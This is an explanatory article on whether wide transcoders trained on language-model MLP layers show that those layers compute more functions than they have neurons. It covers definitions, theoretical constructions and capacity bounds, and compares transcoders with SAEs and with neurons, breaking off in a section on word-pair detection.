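# Do transcoders with more latents than neurons show that language models compute in superposition?

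## MLP layers, transcoders and the argument from counting

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out the steps by which it produces an output. In language models, many of those steps happen in multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which have proved hard to interpret because a single unit, called a neuron, often responds to many unrelated things. One way researchers address this difficulty is to train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP layer while keeping only a small number of its own units active at a time. The transcoder is usually much wider than the layer. Its units are called latents, and people can often describe in a few words what a given latent responds to.

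A transcoder may have several times as many latents as the MLP layer has neurons, in some cases twenty-five times as many. Some researchers conclude from this that the layer must be computing more functions than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition. Others think the extra latents have a different explanation. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as computing a function.

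### The layer as a sum of neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each token. The vector has 768 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) and 5,376 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Each vector passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP layer processes each token separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it.

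Let x be the vector that enters the MLP layer at one token. In a plain MLP the output is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ + c

where the sum runs over the layer's n neurons. Neuron i takes the dot product of x with its input weights wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ, and passes the result through a nonlinearity σ. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds that multiple of one fixed vector, vᵢ, to the output. Apart from the constant c, the layer's behaviour consists entirely of n terms of this kind.

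The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron takes two readings of x and multiplies them:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

The second reading can be negative, so the same neuron can push the output along vᵢ on one text and against it on another. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. When the first reading is large and positive, σ barely changes it, and the activation is close to the product of the two readings. A product pq equals ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)², so large positive activations go with inputs along gᵢ + uᵢ and large negative ones with inputs along gᵢ − uᵢ. These two directions are roughly perpendicular, which supports counting the signs separately. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 sign-split neurons, and anyone who claims that it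 computes more functions than it has neurons should specify which count they mean.

### Storing features and computing them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents or computes, such as a passage being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied the idea that a network represents features as directions in its vector space and can store more features than the space has dimensions. This way of storing features is called representational superposition. A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but it has many more that are nearly perpendicular. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, since one active feature looks like a slight activation of others. Interference stays low when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. In one experiment, a small network had to compress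 five features into two numbers and then recover them. It kept only the two most important features when features were frequent, but when they were rare it began to store extra ones, using directions that were not all perpendicular.

Superposed computation is a stronger claim. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) says that a layer computes in superposition if the circuit it implements has more output features than the layer has neurons. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) uses the term in the same way, for a layer that evaluates more functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with 50 neurons that appears to do this for 100 functions.

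The two kinds of superposition are easy to confuse in a real model because features share dimensions in an MLP layer's output however the neurons compute them. The 10,240 neurons of a Gemma 3 4B layer write into a vector of 2,560 numbers. Even if every neuron computed exactly one feature, there would be four features per output dimension. Finding more features than dimensions at the output is therefore weak evidence of how many functions the neurons computed.

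What separates the two is a rule for when a layer has computed something. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, supply the main ingredient. They consider features f₁, f₂ and so on that are either 0 or 1, and call them linearly represented in a vector a(x), with error ε, if each has a read-off vector rₖ such that

|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε for every input x

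Under the criterion used here, a layer computes a function if a linear read-off (which may include a constant) recovers the function from the layer's output and no such read-off recovers it from the layer's input. If a read-off can already recover the function from the input, the layer has at most passed it along.

The logical AND of two features b₁ and b₂ is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The best linear approximation to it from the input is (b₁ + b₂)/2 − ¼, which gives −¼ when neither feature is present, ¼ when one is, and ¾ when both are, so it is off by ¼ in every case. No other weights do better. For any linear formula, the value with both features present plus the value with neither equals the sum of the values for the two cases with one feature present. For the AND, these sums differ by 1, so the errors over the four cases must total at least 1, and at least one of them must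 be ¼ or more. A single neuron that computes ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1) gets all four cases right. So for any ε below ¼, the AND is something the layer computed.

A looser standard is linear separability, which requires only that some direction and threshold separate the positive cases from the negative ones. By that standard, the AND is already present in the input, since b₁ + b₂ exceeds 1½ exactly when both features are present. Hänni and colleagues reject this standard because a network cannot always use features that are merely separable. There may be no MLP layer that makes the AND of two such features separable. Transcoders provide another reason to reject it. A ReLU latent is on exactly when a linear function of the input exceeds a threshold, so everything it detects is already separable in the input, and a test based on separability would count none of it as computed by the layer.

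The error term is also necessary. Any linear read-off from n neurons is a weighted sum of n activations plus a constant, so apart from constants, at most n linearly independent functions can be read from a layer exactly. Going beyond n requires allowing some error on each. The functions must also be independent, because the sum of two readable functions is readable with a somewhat larger error, and counting such sums would let us make the total as large as we liked.

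### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had floated and worked it out in detail. Their transcoder receives the same x as the MLP layer and computes

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Row j of W_enc is latent j's encoder direction, the direction it reads, and column j of W_dec is its decoder direction, the one it writes. This is the form of a plain MLP, with latents where the neurons were, and the likeness invites a comparison of the two counts. What makes the latents behave differently is the training objective. For each input the training procedure minimises

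‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error between the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's output. The second adds up the activations of all the latents, so every active latent increases the loss. The constant λ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity.

Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK transcoder keeps the K largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU transcoder learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero, leaving the rest unchanged. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU dictionaries for the whole Gemma 3 family, with a penalty that grows with the squared gap between the number of active latents and a target number. They also trained skip transcoders, which add a term W_skip x to the output. This term can capture the linear part of the layer's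 behaviour, so no latents are needed for it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same two equations as a transcoder, but it reconstructs the vector it receives. The latents of an SAE on the MLP output therefore describe what the layer writes, but not which inputs made the layer write it. A transcoder predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, so each of its latents pairs something in the input with something in the output and looks like a candidate for a function that the layer computes. This is why the counting argument uses transcoders rather than SAEs.

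Researchers use different names for these units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prefer "feature" in *Circuit Tracing* because the units play a computational role. McDougall and colleagues use "latent" to distinguish the learned unit from the concept it may or may not represent. "Latent" is the safer word here because the question is whether these units correspond to anything in the model.

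Three numbers describe how well a transcoder does its job.

- **L0** is the average number of latents active on one token. A transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues trained on Pythia-410M, a small open model, had an L0 of 44 out of 32,768 latents.
- **FVU**, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the squared error of the imitation divided by the squared error of always guessing the layer's average output. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than the average.
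- **KL divergence** compares the model's next-token probabilities p with the probabilities q that it gives once the transcoder has taken the layer's place. It is Σₜ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)) over all possible next tokens t, averaged over a body of text.

FVU counts all errors in the output vector equally, even those that affect nothing later in the model. KL divergence reflects only errors that change the model's prediction, so a transcoder can score well on one metric and badly on the other.

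### How large the dictionaries are

The table gives the sizes of some published transcoders. The GPT-2 small figure follows from Dunefsky and colleagues' recipe, and the others come from Shabalin and Piotrowski's inventory. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of neurons.

| Model | Input dimension | Neurons per layer | Latents | Expansion factor | Latents per sign-split neuron |
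|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 3,072 | 24,576 | 8.0 | not gated |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 10,240 | 262,144 | 25.6 | 12.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 21,504 | 262,144 | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (narrow) | 4,096 | 14,336 | 32,768 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (wide) | 4,096 | 14,336 | 131,072 | 9.1 | 4.6 |

Many published multiples compare the number of latents with the input dimension, not the number of neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues describe their dictionaries as 32 times the model's dimensionality, which for GPT-2 small is 8 times the number of neurons. The two Llama transcoders labeled "8x" and "32x" have a little over 2 and 9 times as many latents as neurons, respectively.

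Whoever trains a transcoder chooses the number of latents beforehand, so that number is not a measurement of the layer. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with roughly 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents for selected layers of every Gemma 3 model. For a single layer of the 27B model, the narrowest transcoder has fewer latents than the layer has neurons, and the widest has twelve times as many. Shabalin and Piotrowski went up to a million latents on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about a hundred per neuron. Some latents in a wide transcoder also go unused. In one of the 262,144-latent transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, only about 175,000 latents ever fired on their sample of web text.

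### The counting argument

Elhage and colleagues conjectured that the networks people train in practice are, in some sense, noisy simulations of much larger and very sparse ones. A good transcoder looks like a recovered copy of that larger network, and the inference from its size goes like this:

1. The transcoder fits. On ordinary text its output stays close to the layer's, with few latents active on each token.
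2. Its latents, which outnumber the neurons, are distinct. They are not one function several times over.
3. Each latent is a nonlinear function of the layer's input, and picks out something that no linear read-off could recover from that input.
4. The layer computes what the transcoder computes. The latents' functions are the layer's own.
5. Therefore the layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

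Premise 1 is a matter of degree. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, a variant whose latents can also write to later layers. Their largest version picked the same next token as the original model on half of a set of test prompts. Premise 3 needs the stricter wording because it would be trivial if "nonlinear" meant only that the latent has a ReLU. Premise 4 does not follow no matter how good the fit is, because two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original.

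Each alternative explanation implies that a different premise is false. If only the layer's inputs and outputs are in superposition, premise 3 fails, because the latents mark properties that a linear readout could already find in the input. If many latents split a few functions among them, premise 2 fails, because the latents are not distinct. If training the dictionary produced many of the latents, through its width, sparsity penalty or random initial weights, premise 4 fails for those latents, because nothing in the layer corresponds to them.

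None of these objections has to apply to every latent to defeat the counting argument, and how many latents each must rule out depends heavily on the dictionary. If nine in ten latents were removed from the widest Gemma 3 4B transcoder in the table, it would still have more latents than the layer has sign-split neurons. The narrow Llama transcoder would have fewer once an eighth of its latents were removed, but that might only mean that someone chose a small dictionary.

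## How a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons

Hänni and colleagues proved that the counting argument's conclusion is possible by designing a layer of ReLU neurons in which far more functions can be read from the activations than there are neurons. The layer does this by having many functions share each neuron, which adds a small error to every function.

### Every pairwise AND from shared neurons

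Suppose the input consists of m variables, each either on (1) or off (0), with at most s of them on at any time. The task is to make the AND of every pair readable from the layer. The obvious solution is to give each pair its own neuron. This takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, so the number of neurons grows with the square of m.

Hänni and colleagues let the pairs share neurons instead.

1. For each neuron, pick a random subset of the variables by including each variable independently with probability p.
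2. Give the neuron an input weight of 1 on every variable in its subset, a weight of 0 on all the others, and a bias of −1. If c variables in the subset are on, the neuron's activation is ReLU(c − 1), which is zero unless at least two of them are on.
3. To read the AND of a particular pair, take all the neurons whose subsets contain both variables and average their activations.

A single neuron's output is ambiguous, because any two variables in its subset can make it fire. The average over all neurons whose subsets contain a given pair is much less ambiguous, because those subsets share few other variables.

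For example, 1,000 variables form 499,500 pairs. With 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each neuron's subset has about 100 variables and so covers about 5,000 pairs. Any given pair falls inside about 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 of the subsets. When exactly two variables are on, the average activation of those 100 neurons depends on how many of the two belong to the pair. If both do, all 100 neurons have an activation of 1, so the average is 1. If only one does, a neuron in this group fires only if its subset also contains the other active variable, which is true of about 10 of the 100, so the average is about 0.1. If neither does, about one of the 100 subsets contains both active variables, so the average is about 0.01.

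The correct answers are 1, 0 and 0, so the typical error is at most 0.1. The best linear read-off from the input has an error of ¼ on an AND, so by the criterion used here the layer has computed these ANDs. A pair typically shares ten neurons, give or take three, with a particular outsider, but for a few pairs in every hundred, some outsider shares enough to push the reading above ¼. Even the worst combination should stay well below ½, so rounding each reading to 0 or 1 gives the right answer for all 499,500 pairs, which is about fifty functions per neuron.

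### Interference and sparsity

The unwanted 0.1 is interference, which here comes from overlapping sets of neurons rather than overlapping directions. When two variables are on, it affects the 1,996 pairs that have exactly one member on, and the output for each is about 0.1 instead of 0.

An error of that size is harmless by itself, but it grows as more variables turn on. When one member of a pair is on along with some outsiders, the activation of each neuron in the pair's group equals the number of those outsiders in its subset, so every outsider adds about 0.1 to the average. With ten outsiders on, the average reaches 1. The average is also 1 when both members are on with no outsiders, so no threshold can separate the two cases. The design therefore needs sparse inputs.

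In the general theorem, Hänni and colleagues fix s and the permitted error ε, let m grow, and set p = log² m/√n, where n is the number of neurons. The error is then of order s² log² m/√n when one member of the pair is on, and s³ log⁴ m/n when neither is on. On the order of log⁸ m/ε² neurons are enough to keep every error below ε. An appendix lets s grow roughly as the cube root of n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cube root is about 22.

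A power of log m eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of m, so the ratio of neurons to ANDs approaches zero as m grows. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that log⁸ m is about 25 billion when m is a million. That is a twentieth of the number of pairs, but far wider than any layer in use. The formula for p is also of little use at small sizes. For 1,000 variables and 10,000 neurons, it gives 0.48 with natural logarithms, which would put almost half the variables in each subset. The example uses 0.1 because that value works.

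The theorem also assumes that each variable has its own input coordinate. In a language model, the variables would be in superposition. Hänni and colleagues handle this by estimating each variable with its read-off vector and then applying the random-subset weights to the estimates. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can combine them. The estimates are noisy, so the layer must be wider. The paper's theorem for this case gives a width of about √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors, while its abstract gives a more conservative m^(2/3). Both are far below the m²/2 neurons that the obvious solution needs.

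*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the interference that comes from storing the variables this way. Each variable gets a random direction in a space of d dimensions, and the directions of the s variables that are on are added together. A separate threshold unit reads each pairwise AND from the sum, so all the interference comes from the storage. The interference on a single reading is of order √(s/d). The paper gives several formulas for the number of dimensions needed, which differ in how strictly they count errors and where they put the threshold. With 262,144 variables and the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's input vector, all the formulas allow ten variables to be on at once, but none allows twenty. The formulas are approximations that become exact only in the limit of large sizes. They also require all 34 billion ANDs to be correct, which is much more than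 a language model would need. Still, they suggest that "sparse" here means tens of active features at most, not hundreds.

### How many functions fit

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved upper and lower bounds on how far this kind of sharing can go. In their problem, the network must compute the AND of each pair in a chosen list of m′ pairs of variables and output the results in the list's order. The architecture is fixed, but its parameters can differ for each list.

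A counting argument gives the lower limit on the number of neurons. Even for one fixed set of m′ pairs there are m′! possible orders, and the network needs a different parameter setting for each. Distinguishing these settings takes log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log m′. If each parameter holds a constant number of bits, the network needs on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. A network built from a constant number of n × n matrices has on the order of n² parameters, so it needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons. The argument does not depend on the activation function, so it applies to gated MLPs too. It also holds when the network makes errors, provided the network is right on more than half of a suitable set of test inputs.

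Adler and Shavit designed a ReLU network that solves every such problem with about √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters, in a constant number of layers, when at most two inputs are on. Where each variable feeds only a few ANDs, the network assigns a random set of neurons to each AND and routes both of that AND's variables to those neurons. The random-subset design instead assigns a set of neurons to each variable and computes each AND where its variables' sets overlap. Adler and Shavit's network rounds its outputs back to exact zeros and ones so that later layers can build on them without accumulating errors.

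The table applies both limits to the Gemma 3 4B transcoder with 262,144 latents, counting each latent as one computed feature. It uses base-2 logarithms and sets the unknown constants to one, so the figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| | At least | For 262,144 features | Enough, by construction | For 262,144 features | The layer has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | √(m′ log m′) | 2,200 | √m′ log m′ | 9,200 | 10,240 |
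| Parameters | m′ log m′ | 4.7 million | m′ log² m′ | 85 million | 78.6 million |

The layer's width is well above the lower limit and about equal to the upper one, so the number of latents is not an obstacle in itself. The lower limit would allow several million features in a layer this wide.

The upper limit in the table assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing s active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order s·2^s·log m, and for s = 20, s·2^s alone is more than 20 million. The sizes in the "enough" columns are therefore not guaranteed to be enough for a real layer with dozens of active features. This factor applies to only one design, and the random-subset layer tolerates extra active inputs much better. The neuron figures also assume square matrices, whereas each of the Gemma layer's matrices is 2,560 by 10,240, so the row for parameters is the better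 guide.

Hänni and colleagues need only a power of log m neurons to compute all m²/2 pairs, which for large m is far below the minimum that Adler and Shavit proved. Both results can hold because, as Shi and colleagues note, the tasks are different. "All pairs" is a single fixed task, so the layer's parameters do not have to encode which pairs to compute or where to put the answers. Adler and Shavit's minimum is what it takes to be able to compute any list of pairs, and one particular list may need far fewer neurons. The minimum is also lower when the order of the outputs doesn't matter. In that case, if errors are allowed and the list covers no more than half of all possible pairs, the requirement drops from m′ log m′ bits to the order of m′.

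Parameters are also the limiting resource for more complicated functions. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) studied how to pack many small neural networks into one large one, and found that the number that fit depends on the small networks' total parameter count, not their neuron count. Their calculation of how errors spread over several layers was wrong, and Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) corrected it with a modified construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. The main source of error in that construction is leakage from active circuits into inactive ones, similar to the interference between pairs above. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected framework with hand-coded weights and found a regime where it works, but that regime leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

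### The layer has 300 parameters per latent

The transcoder's size looks more suspicious if what matters is the number of parameters. Each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction of 2,560 numbers each, or 5,120 in total. The transcoder's 262,144 latents therefore have about 1.34 billion parameters, leaving out biases and thresholds. The MLP layer's three matrices have 78.6 million in total, so the transcoder is 17 times as large as the layer it imitates, and the layer has only 300 parameters for each latent. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with a million latents on one layer of the same model, and that layer has only about 75 parameters for each latent.

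This rules out one strong version of the claim, that the layer could implement any set of 262,144 latents. The counting argument behind the lower limit shows why. If each of the layer's parameters takes 16 bits, the layer has about 2^(1.26 billion) possible settings. Even if every number in a transcoder's encoder and decoder could take only two values, there would be 2^(1.34 billion) possible transcoders. Some of these are the same transcoder with its latents in a different order, but too few to affect the comparison. The transcoders outnumber the layer's settings by so much that almost all of them compute something the layer cannot compute under any setting.

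But a trained transcoder's latents are learned by imitating one particular layer rather than chosen freely, so they can be related to one another in whatever ways the layer's functions are. In the worked example, the layer's 10,000 neurons have 10 million input weights, or 20 for each of the 499,500 ANDs. A dictionary with a separate latent for every AND would use 1,000 encoder weights per latent, 50 times as many as the layer uses per AND. That ratio is worse than Gemma's, yet the layer computes all the ANDs. It can do so because the ANDs all draw on the same 1,000 variables, and much of what a separate latent would specify is common to thousands of others.

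The same could be true of Gemma. Suppose that each latent combines two features from a common stock of 262,144. Specifying which two takes at most 36 bits, and the layer has 300 parameters per latent, which hold 4,800 bits at 16 bits each. By this count, the layer has plenty of room for 262,144 distinct functions if they are built from shared parts, but not if each function needs thousands of numbers of its own.

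If the latents are the layer's own functions, the parameter count implies that they must be closely related. This does little to settle the dispute, because latents that are fragments of the same few functions would be closely related too.

### Readable functions in a random layer

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random Gaussian input weights and no biases makes all the pairwise ANDs readable without being designed or trained to do so. This is another reason not to infer much from capacity.

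The read-off for a pair adds the activations of the neurons whose weights on the two variables have the same sign, subtracts the activations of the neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result. If at most one of the variables is on, the two groups have the same average activation and cancel. If both are on, the two weights add up in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the inputs to the first group are more spread out. Since a ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, a wider spread means a higher average activation, and the rescaled difference between the groups gives the AND. The remaining error shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

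By the criterion used here, this random layer computes more functions than it has neurons. Meeting the criterion shows that a function is present in the layer's activations, but not that training put it there or that anything later in the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues similarly caution that in interpretability work, finding a concept with a linear read-off, even one that explains a high percentage of the variance, may not be strong evidence that the model uses the concept. They extend this caution to features found by sparse autoencoders.

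The counting argument is informative about language models only if the transcoder's latents correspond to functions that training built into the layer, and not just to some of the many functions that could be read from almost any wide layer. Training can apparently produce superposed computation in small networks on artificial tasks, although not necessarily in the form of these constructions. For the all-pairs task, *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes dense circuits instead of sparse random subsets. Some researchers expect the harm from interference to outweigh the benefits of superposed computation in a real language model. The capacity results are compatible with either outcome, since they show that a layer like Gemma's has room for superposed computation but not that training used it.

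## The case that the latents are functions the layer computes

A layer like Gemma's can compute far more functions than it has neurons, and some researchers think training makes it do so. They argue that text has an enormous number of properties that are worth detecting but rarely present. An ideal network would have a separate neuron for each property, and almost all of those neurons would be inactive on any given token. Real layers are much narrower, so in their view training packs the ideal network's functions into fewer neurons, which causes some interference. A wide transcoder would then recover part of the ideal network.

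### The larger, sparser network

The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They also trained small networks that computed absolute values in superposition, which suggested that a small network could imitate a larger one's calculations as well as hold its features. They cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would generalize to real networks. Later work on packing many small networks into one, starting with *Circuits in Superposition*, made the idea more precise.

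Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for the larger network inside a real but tiny language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations. The smallest SAE had 512 latents and the largest had 131,072, or 256 per neuron, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. They used more latents than neurons because they already believed that the layer represented more features than it had neurons and did correspondingly more nonlinear computation, so the width of their SAEs can't be used to confirm that belief.

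A set of 512 numbers normally doesn't determine 4,096 activations uniquely, but it can if only a few of the activations are nonzero. Stronger algorithms than an SAE exist for recovering them, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these algorithms might recover features that the model itself could not access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so a later layer could plausibly find whatever the SAE finds.

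One of the latents that Bricken and colleagues found responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. Bricken and colleagues also looked at the 20 texts that most strongly activated each neuron and found a single Arabic text, on one neuron's list. The neuron whose activity best tracked the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. A second model, trained from different random weights, yielded a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first latent.

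This is good evidence that the layer's activations contain a feature that no single neuron isolates. It is weaker evidence that the layer computes the feature, because a token's script is largely apparent from the token itself, and a linear probe could probably find it in the layer's input. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features are real components of a model or a convenient description of it, though they thought the match between the two models favoured the first view.

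### Why imitating the layer is better evidence

An SAE describes a set of vectors, whatever produced them. Suppose an MLP layer only rotated its input. If the input held 10,000 features in superposition, the output would too, and a wide SAE trained on the output could find all 10,000 even though the layer had computed none of them. Ameisen and colleagues say more generally that SAEs decompose representations rather than computations. A transcoder has to predict the layer's output from its input alone, so it can be accurate only if it captures the relation between the two.

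Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an imaginary researcher who is studying SAE features before and after an MLP layer. By altering the model's activity on one text, the researcher finds that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate some later feature. This leaves open whether English surnames would do the same on another text, or whether Polish surnames always do. With transcoders, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one at the same token is

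(earlier latent's activation) × (earlier decoder direction · later encoder direction)

The second factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. It describes how the latents are connected in general, provided the transcoders are accurate.

A transcoder that is accurate on ordinary text can still be wrong elsewhere, so Ameisen and colleagues altered activations in their replacement model, made the corresponding change in the real model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the errors in magnitude were worse for larger dictionaries. The worse errors in larger dictionaries are a problem for the view that widening a dictionary recovers more of the true network, although Ameisen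 and colleagues suspect that the errors in magnitude come from how the replacement model handles normalisation.

### Comparisons with SAEs

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the vector each was trained to approximate with its approximation and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. At a given L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better on all three models, even though predicting a layer's output from its input seems harder than reconstructing the output from itself. The gap seemed to widen with model size. The learning rate may have favoured the transcoders, because the researchers had tuned it on them.

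They also took 50 random latents from a transcoder for one layer of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's inputs, shuffled them, and looked for an interpretable pattern in each without knowing where it came from. They found one in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. The SAE only described the layer's input, so a latent can be interpretable without reflecting anything the layer computed. More suggestively, 16 of the interpretable SAE latents appeared to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder latents.

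In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) automated this kind of judgment. They showed a language model 40 texts on which a latent was active and had it write a description. A model then used the description to decide whether the highlighted tokens in new texts activated the latent. The table gives the accuracy on this test, called fuzzing, averaged over about 500 latents. All the dictionaries kept 32 latents active on each token.

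| Model | Latents | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
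| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The SAEs reconstructed the layer's outputs. Transcoder latents were easier to describe in every comparison, and their descriptions remained accurate over more of each latent's range of activation. One explanation is that the transcoders found natural pairings of a condition in the input with an effect on the output. But transcoder latents read from the layer's input, and the scores depend only on when a latent is active, so the difference might mainly reflect that features in the inputs are easier to describe than features in the outputs. On Pythia-160M, the only model where Paulo and colleagues tested plain transcoders, the plain transcoders increased the loss more than the SAEs did. Skip transcoders, which have an extra linear term, were better on both ease of description and loss.

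### Comparisons with neurons

If the latents are closer than the neurons to the functions the layer computes, a given behaviour should require fewer latents than neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 37. Earlier researchers had traced much of this ability to the model's second-to-last MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that differed only in the starting year. They ranked the layer's neurons and its transcoder's latents by how much their activations varied across the prompts, and set all but the top k to zero. They measured how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones.

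Dunefsky and colleagues found that a handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, and that matching them took many more neurons. The three latents that varied most responded to starting years in particular ranges and raised the probability of the years that followed. The transcoder did better than the neurons until the researchers added the 24th latent, which raised the probability of all the years about equally and sharply reduced performance. Even the whole transcoder performed worse than the original layer.

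Spreading one behaviour over many neurons is not enough for superposed computation, because here a few functions use a larger number of neurons. The same neurons must also serve many other behaviours, which this experiment did not measure.

In a broader comparison on their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues tested the cross-layer transcoder against an ordinary transcoder for each layer and against the model's own neurons, with activations below a threshold set to zero. They tried a range of thresholds. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on reconstruction error at a given L0, on automated interpretability scores, and on how often the replacement chose the same next token as the original model. The largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million latents across all layers, had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% at an L0 of 88.

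This is what the packing hypothesis predicts. If each function is spread over many neurons, setting the small activations to zero removes a piece of many functions at once. But Ameisen and colleagues had trained the latents to be accurate when few are active, and the neurons had no such training. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found that neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence once a trained linear map corrects the neurons' output, so at least part of the transcoders' advantage came from the extra training.

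### Latents that respond to combinations

Good scores do not show what kind of functions the latents compute. The simplest functions that the layer might have computed, rather than passed along, are those that detect a combination of properties.

Dunefsky and colleagues found a likely example in GPT-2 small while trying to work out what randomly chosen latents did without reading the texts that activated them. They traced strong contributions to one latent from a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening parenthesis further back. They guessed that the latent responded to semicolons inside citations. When they then read the texts, the strongest examples included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

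Ameisen and colleagues studied a cleaner case, two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", they found latents that are active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promote answers ending in 5. They call these lookup-table features, and they explain why the network needs an intermediate step that detects particular pairs of digits. A unit that applies a threshold to a sum of inputs cannot respond to every pair of digits that adds up to 5 without also responding to other pairs. Its total input for 1+4 and 2+3 together equals its total input for 1+3 and 2+4 together, so if it is active on the first two sums, it must also be active on at least one of the others. The same arithmetic stops a linear formula from computing an AND.

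Interventions supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of the latents for "ends in 6", the lookup latents weakened and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. But reversing the latents for "ends in 9" gave 91, rather than the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest.

These latents are the right kind of function, but there are only 55 unordered pairs of final digits, so a layer with thousands of neurons could use a separate neuron for each pair. A family of combinations has to be much larger to support the counting argument.

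### Word pairs in early layers

Common word pairs are such a family. Detecting "social security" means detecting "security" with "social" just before it, which is an AND. In a billion tokens of web text, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 11,614 pairs that occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough near misses for a test. That is already more than the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, though fewer than its 20,480 sign-split neurons.

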